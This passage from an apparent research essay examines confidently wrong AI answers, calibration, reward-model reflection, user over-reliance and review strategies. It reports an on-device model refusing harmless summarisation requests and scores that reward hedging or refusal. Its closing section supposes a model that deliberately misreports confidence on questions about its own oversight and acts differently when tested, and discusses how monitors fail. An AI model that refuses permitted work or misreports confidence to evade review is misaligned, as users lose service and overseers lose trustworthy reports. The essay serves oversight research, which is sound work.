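*CAMEL* (Zhu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that works like this and measures what it misses. The system is a reward model, which judges which of two replies is better so that developers can train other models on its verdicts. It first gives a verdict in a single token. If that verdict is at least about 148 times as probable as the other (a difference of 5 in log-probability), it stands. Otherwise the model writes a short reflection and gives a second verdict. The table shows the first verdicts on three sets of reply pairs, and how many of the confident mistakes the model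 would have corrected if it had been made to reflect.

| Test | Share of verdicts above the threshold | Error rate above | Error rate below | Confident mistakes a second look would fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 67.3% | 3.0% | 19.0% | 10 of 61 |
| RM-Bench | 58.7% | 12.5% | 37.3% | 385 of 877 |
| JudgeBench | 33.9% | 22.9% | 42.9% | 8 of 48 |

The threshold works, since the verdicts that get a second look are wrong much more often than the rest. But a ratio of 148 to 1 corresponds to a confidence of 0.993, so a calibrated judge would be wrong on at most 0.7% of the verdicts above the threshold. The actual error rates are at least 4, 19 and 34 times as high.

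As the second look corrects doubtful verdicts, confident mistakes make up a larger share of the remaining errors. Based on the published error rates and final accuracies, that share rises from about 25% to 35% on RewardBench, from 32% to 49% on RM-Bench and from 21% to 24% on JudgeBench.

A second look would not have corrected most of the confident mistakes. In one case, a user asked how best to destroy an old building on their own land. The model chose a reply that refused to help, and its verdict did not change when Zhu and colleagues forced it to reflect. Raising the threshold from 5 to 7, which gives more verdicts a second look, added 2.3 points of accuracy on RM-Bench and 0.1 on RewardBench, but lowered accuracy by 1.1 points on JudgeBench. Catching confident errors therefore requires a different reviewer, not just more review by the same model.

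*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) collected answers from more than 420 people and from OpenAI's GPT-5-mini, and used confidence to decide whose answer to accept on each of 952 questions. The best rule was right 69.3% of the time, compared with 68.9% for the model alone, a difference of about four questions. Choosing the human answer exactly when it was the better one would have gained 8.9 points. Confidence was similar for the model's right and wrong answers, so it couldn't be used to identify those questions. However, the participants weren't experts and were much less accurate than the model overall, so sending them more questions would have helped little.

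### Other warning signs often miss confident errors

A confident error would matter less if users could recognize it by other signs. *Confidently Wrong, Silently So* tested this on the small on-device model that made up answers to questions with false premises. It collected 3,019 short answers with a stated confidence of at least 80 out of 100, of which 858 were right and 2,161 were wrong. It then trained a classifier to tell the right answers from the wrong ones using 15 features visible to users, such as length, readability, hedging words and the stated confidence itself.

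The usual measure for such a classifier is the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen right one. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect classifier scores 1. The classifier scored 0.548 and a more flexible one scored 0.566, which is slightly better than chance but of no practical use. Three comparable models scored between 0.542 and 0.641.

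Asking the question again worked much better. Disagreement among five answers had an AUROC of 0.749 on trivia and 0.789 on school mathematics. The audit then let the model answer only when repeated answers agreed. On 103 factual questions, accuracy among the accepted answers rose from 42.7% to 82.8%, but the model answered only 28.2% of the questions. This removed 54 of its 59 confident errors and 20 of its 44 right answers. The 82.8% is based on 29 answers, so the true figure could be anywhere from about 64% to 94%.

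Repeated answers don't help when the model makes the same mistake every time. In *When Local Definitions Are Missing*, Wu and Xiao (2026) studied documents that give familiar words a special meaning. In one contract, "Trademarks" means only the names listed in an appendix. A later clause covers reporting misuse of the Trademarks, but nothing in it hints that a definition is missing. A model that sees this clause without the definition will apply the ordinary meaning and can get the distributor's duties wrong.

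Wu and Xiao used invented vocabularies in most of their tests to control which words had unusual meanings. DeepSeek V4 Flash answered 761 such questions without the definitions and got 229 wrong. Wu and Xiao then drew ten more answers from the model to each question. On 93 of the 229, all ten repeated the same wrong answer, so a confidence score based on agreement would have been 1. Taking a majority vote still left 142 errors.

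| Warning sign | AUROC, all questions | AUROC, redefined common words |
|---|---|---|
| Disagreement among ten answers | 0.616 | 0.557 |
| Low stated confidence | 0.617 | 0.463 |

A second model would have missed many of these errors, because DeepSeek was also wrong on 78% of the items GPT-6 Astra got wrong. Adding the source's missing definition to the prompt, however, raised DeepSeek's accuracy from 70% to 97%.

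The two studies probably differ because the errors have different causes. A small model that doesn't know a fact has to guess, and its guesses vary. A model that reads a familiar word in its usual sense has no reason to vary. Repeated sampling is therefore a good check for invented facts but a poor one for consistent misunderstandings. (The answer keys add some uncertainty, since a model drafted them. When two other models checked 20 of the invented-vocabulary questions, both agreed with the key on 18.)

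### One accepted error can outweigh many reviews

We can also use the cost rule from the section on thresholds to calculate how many reviews avoiding one error must be worth to justify checking an answer. The table gives this number for four groups in the example evaluation.

| Confidence | If the user trusts the stated confidence | At the actual error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 2.2 reviews | 2.3 reviews |
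| 0.75 | 4.0 reviews | 4.2 reviews |
| 0.95 | 20 reviews | 17 reviews |
| 0.995 | 200 reviews | 10 reviews |

In the first three rows, the small calibration gaps hardly affect the decision. In the last row, a user who trusts the model skips the review whenever an error costs less than 200 reviews, even though a review is worthwhile when an error costs at least 10. The best reason to care about calibration near certainty is that miscalibration there leads to the wrong decision over a much wider range of costs.

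High stakes alone don't justify giving confident errors more weight, however. Kumaran and colleagues note that in fields such as medicine, an answer that is likely to be wrong usually does more harm than a refusal, but that argument concerns doubtful answers. An accepted error does the same damage at any confidence level. High stakes justify putting more weight on the tail only if confident answers are the ones that people and programs accept unchecked. And if avoiding an error isn't worth the effort of ten reviews, as with a list of film suggestions, even the group at 0.995 isn't worth checking.

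### Doubtful errors can do more harm in total

In the example evaluation, 2,015 of the 2,151 errors have a confidence below 0.9. If users accept all answers equally often, 94% of the errors they accept will be from this group. For the other 136 errors to do as much harm in total, users would have to be 15 times as likely to accept an answer above 0.9 as one below it. Participants in Rathi and colleagues' study relied on confidently worded English replies 66% of the time, so for that ratio to hold, they would have had to rely on doubtfully worded ones less than 5% of the time. Most of the effects of confidence in the other experiments are much smaller than that.

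Some users barely distinguish correct AI advice from incorrect advice. According to Futurism's *Just Giving Up*, 359 people in one experiment followed an AI's advice 92.7% of the time when it was right and 79.8% of the time when it was wrong. The Next Web's *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident* reports an experiment in which access to AI advice cut the share of "I don't know" answers from 44% to 3%. Accuracy fell from 27% to 9%, while people's confidence rose from 30% to 76%.

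This objection is strong for chatbots and search summaries, where people read answers without a fixed rule for checking them. Evaluations of these systems should report the overall error rate first, with the joint high-confidence error rate beside it. Both rates have the same denominator, so together they show what share of the errors were made with high confidence. The ECE or the Brier score can cover calibration at other confidence levels.

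The objection is weak when a program accepts every answer above a confidence threshold, because every error it accepts is then a confident one. It is also weak for models that are nearly always confident. In the medical test from the first section, about three quarters of GPT-6 Sol's errors had a confidence of 0.9 or higher.

### Pressure on the tail rewards hedging and refusal

A developer whose model is judged only on its confident errors can improve the score by making the model sound less sure or answer fewer questions, much like the developers who cap their model's confidence at 0.89, but this may not help users. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* describes an earlier experiment in which hedging made people less confident in the AI's answers and less likely to accept them, but did not make their decisions more accurate. However, *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs*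 (2025) cites a study in which first-person hedges, such as "I'm not sure, but...", reduced reliance on wrong answers.

Models can also refuse the wrong requests. The on-device model that made up so many answers also refused to summarize 57 of 310 harmless texts, such as emails and news articles. The three comparable models refused none. Switching on the developer's more permissive setting made almost no difference. Pushing such a model to refuse more often would make it reject more harmless requests and might not reduce the number of answers it makes up.

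This concern applies most to general assistants and to training with these measures, where a model can learn to exploit whatever the score leaves out. Reporting the conditional error rate together with coverage and the refusal rate on answerable requests reveals excessive caution. The proper score that puts all its weight on thresholds above 0.9 is better for training than an error count, provided that right answers earn a separate reward.

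### When someone reviews every answer

The premise about triage fails if a radiologist reads every scan or a lawyer checks every citation, because no answer skips review. The relevant count is then the errors that reviewers miss. In the example evaluation, a reviewer who misses only 5% of the errors with confidence below 0.99 lets 106 through. Even if the same reviewer misses half of the errors at 0.995, only 20 more get through.

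People who review every answer can still be swayed by the AI's errors. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI system. The first ten suggestions were right, to establish trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the share fell from 82.3% to 45.5%.

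Xu and colleagues saw a milder version of this. On the questions where GPT-5-mini was least confident, they showed people the model's two most likely answers with short explanations. People's accuracy rose by 17.4 points where the model was right but by only 5.3 points where it was wrong, and the smaller rise could be chance.

When people review every answer, the main figure should be the error rate after review, measured in a test where reviewers see the model's answers as they would at work. Splitting this rate by the displayed confidence shows whether reviewers check confident answers less carefully. If they do, high-confidence errors deserve extra weight. Otherwise, an error that gets past the reviewer matters as much at 0.6 confidence as at 0.99.

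### Deliberate misreporting

All the measures so far assume that a model's confidence, however inaccurate, isn't chosen to mislead. A model that misreports its confidence on purpose could report 0.995 confidence in exactly the answers a reviewer should reject, report honestly the rest of the time, and have excellent test results.

Ordinary test questions are unlikely to reveal this. Suppose the model misreports on one confident answer in 10,000, for example only when a question concerns its own oversight. If a test has 598 confident answers and all are right, it can support a claim that at most 0.5% of such answers are wrong. But if the questions are a random sample of real use, a test of that size has about a 6% chance of including a case where the model misreports. The chance is lower still if the model can recognize a test and behaves differently in one.

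Using a second model as a monitor may not solve the problem. Three of Xu and colleagues' question sets concerned deception, such as spotting sabotage by an AI agent. On these, GPT-5-mini's confidence had an AUROC of about 0.50, no better than chance, so it was useless for deciding which verdicts a person should check. This didn't test deliberate misreporting, because GPT-5-mini was judging possible deception by others. But using a monitor's confidence to choose what people review can fail in the cases where oversight matters most.

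The objection applies to the oversight of AI agents that may have been trained, by accident or design, to pursue goals their developers don't share. Reweighting the tail can't answer it, because every tail measure depends on the confidence the model reports. Checks have to select answers some other way, and the simplest is to review a random sample of the accepted answers. In the example evaluation, reviewing 20 random answers from the 400 at 0.995 has an 88% chance of finding at least one error, compared with about 10% if the model were calibrated. But if the model misreports on only one answer in 10,000, reviewers would need about 30,000 random checks for a 95% chance of finding at least one case.

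Internal signals could make the search faster. Kumaran and colleagues decoded the models' internal activity from just before each answer and found more information about confidence there than in either the token probabilities or the stated confidence. Xu and colleagues suggest using such signals to detect when a model is confidently wrong. The detector would need a separate test on models trained to misreport, because detecting honest mistakes wouldn't show that it can detect deliberate misreporting.
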